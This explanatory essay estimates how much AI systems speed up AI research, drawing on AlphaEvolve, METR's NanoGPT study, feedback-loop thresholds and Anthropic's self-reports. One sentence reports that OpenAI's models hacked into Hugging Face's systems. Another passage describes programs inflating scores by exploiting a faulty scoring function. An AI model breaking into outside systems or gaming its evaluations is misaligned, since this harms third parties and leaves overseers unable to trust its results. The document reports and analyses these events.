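On any of these estimates, the most-quoted case of an AI system improving its own training was worth between a day and a half and nine days. The possible gain from speeding up this routine was also small. The AI system made the routine 23% faster, which cut its running time by 19%. Since this saved 1% of Gemini's total training time, the routine must have taken up about 5% of it. Removing the routine altogether would have been worth about two and a half weeks.

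AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a 0.7% gain equals about two days of growth. The system also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in a future Google chip and made a standard routine for graphics processors up to 32.5% faster.

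These are single results, but a forecast depends on how often such results arrive. It would take about 109 separate 1% cuts each year to produce the whole threefold trend. An AI system that found one such cut a week would raise the rate of progress by nearly half, if people's own contribution stayed the same. Google has not said how many there have been since May 2025, and companies tend to announce their successes, so it is hard to guess whether the true rate is high or low.

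The calculation also leaves out the engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning such routines used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, so the experts can work on other things. But the 1% is less impressive if experts could do the job in weeks, because they would probably have found much of the saving themselves. In that case, AlphaEvolve provided a three-day gain a few weeks early.

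### Agents on an algorithm that people have already tuned

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes. METR (2026) used it to measure how much AI agents can add after people have made the obvious improvements. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a person now needs about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. METR then started agents from a record set in March 2026, spent more than $10,000, and looked for the budget at which agents and people make equal progress. In the apple-picking example, that budget was $3,400.

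The lead on NanoGPT was worth between nothing and $3,000 of human work, depending on the model. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise when METR timed their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of only a little over 1%. The Decoder reports that people have put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest.

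This is very different from the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, although both tasks involve making training code faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The easy-gains reading therefore describes AI research on AI quite well, since agents make very large gains on code that nobody has tuned but small ones on code that many people have.

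The contest's improvements can also be compared by how widely developers have reused them. The Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model's internal settings during training, came out of work on NanoGPT in October 2024. It cut the record by 21%, and developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion settings. Two improvements that Cunningham and Shetty attribute to AI systems saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with library calls and the other by merging two operations.

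METR's estimate could soon be out of date. According to The Decoder, it did not cover newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The agents also used their budget wastefully, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, though METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would have improved the best result. METR did not measure how well people do with an agent's help, which is how most people use agents.

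### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Small gains could still matter if each one makes the next easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback must be for progress to speed up without extra people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

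The feedback loop has three steps. First, better algorithms raise ability, and in past data, a 1% gain in efficiency goes with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. Second, higher ability makes researchers more productive, by an amount per point that nobody has measured well. Third, more research effort yields better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency, because both have recently grown about threefold a year. If each point on the index makes research 15% more productive, a 0.065-point rise makes it about 1% more productive. That leads to another 1% gain in efficiency, so the original gain reproduces itself. Progress accelerates if the productivity gain per point is above 15%, and the feedback fades if it is below.

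They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at fourfold, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken a ninefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only 4% per point.

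Feedback below the threshold still adds to the initial gain. At 9% per point, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. At 4% per point, the total is about 1.4%. On these figures, Google's 1% cut was eventually worth between five and eight days instead of three.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's self-reported 9% would then exceed it, but the survey's 4% would not. It is just as possible that the threshold is higher, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, and if the same progress takes more effort, the return on effort is lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

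Even a loop that passes the test can stall. If training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only the second, the total can never fall below half its original level. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort and give the efficiency of low-level routines as an example of something with a natural limit. AlphaEvolve improved such routines for Google. Algorithmic gains may also depend on growing computing power. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available chips, so automated research would achieve little without more hardware.

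Tom Cunningham worked on the apple-picking model, METR's NanoGPT study and this paper, so these three sources are not independent witnesses for slower forecasts.

### The case for faster forecasts

In its report, Anthropic accepts most of these facts but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that breakthrough ideas in AI come years apart and that nearly all the progress in between is incremental work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Even if it never learns to choose good problems, people could choose them and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic estimates that setting direction takes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of up to 20 times.

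So the two camps can use the same formula and disagree about f, the share of research that AI helps with. Someone thinking of AlphaEvolve would count only research that a computer can score, which may be 10% of the total, while Anthropic counts everything except direction-setting. The reported fourfold rise in output at Anthropic is a rough check on which is closer to the truth, because AI can't make research four times faster without helping with at least 75% of the work. If the real figure is twofold, the minimum is 50%. Either way, unless the staff are badly mistaken about their own output, AI's help at Anthropic must extend well beyond research that a computer can score.

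The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 employees in a March 2026 poll, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. But the same review criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the chance that AI research speeds up substantially before anyone has fully automated it. A forecaster who waits for full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

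In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement. In August, Claude worked at level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February, and at level 3 or above for more than 90%. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

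The 26% should not be put into the formula to get a maximum speed-up of 1.35, because Claude also contributes to much of the other 74% and still needs supervision on the 26%. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, similarly argues that a growing AI share does not show that the improvements made in one round of self-improvement increase the capacity to make more in the next.

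Forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's report, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. They also cite a METR pilot study from August 2025, in which experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. If computing power for training keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, reaching that rate would require algorithms to improve between five and six times as fast as now, and by Amdahl's law AI would then have to speed up more than 80% of the research behind those improvements.

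Companies may also decide to slow down, which a speed-up formula doesn't account for. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's September update on automating research mentioned a pause in some training, after the company found that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Research without an automatic score

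AlphaEvolve's results come from problems where a test takes almost no time or compute. An experiment that the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026 shows what such quick tests make possible. Cunningham and Shetty describe how his agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code, at about five minutes each, and kept about 20. In two days, the time needed to train the model to GPT-2's level fell by about 11%. A 3% success rate was acceptable because each failure took so little time.

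Tests are expensive in other parts of AI research. METR notes that nobody may be able to tell how well a new pretraining method works on the largest models without spending millions of dollars on computing. Even at $1 million per test, Karpathy's 700 tries would cost $700 million. METR expects some important work to be cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster. Researchers also often test pretraining ideas on small models first, but those tests are useful only if they predict the results on large models.

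A high score can mislead when it doesn't reflect progress on the underlying problem. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed all the experiments themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring, however. The result also did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells, so the agents' large lead on the score did not clearly extend to the underlying problem.

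The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Some programs got high scores by returning a type of data that the scoring function mishandled, and the scores of others crept up by chance without real progress. The eleven mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 16 each per week, and part of their work was finding such faults and restating the problem. This work grows with the number of searches, so faster search doesn't remove it. The study's interface includes a second AI system that checks new set-ups for known tricks, which may reduce the work.

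Choosing the next step in an investigation is even harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held for the best model, more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be poor before the judge preferred the model's choices more often than the researcher's.

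How far AI can go without quick tests also depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), an unfinished draft, compares research to exploring a landscape in fog. If the height of each point is random, an explorer can find a peak only by visiting many points, and intelligence doesn't help. If the landscape has hidden structure, a clever explorer can infer from a few visits where the high ground probably is. Multiplication schemes have such structure in their symmetries, but people had to notice it before an ordinary search could use it.
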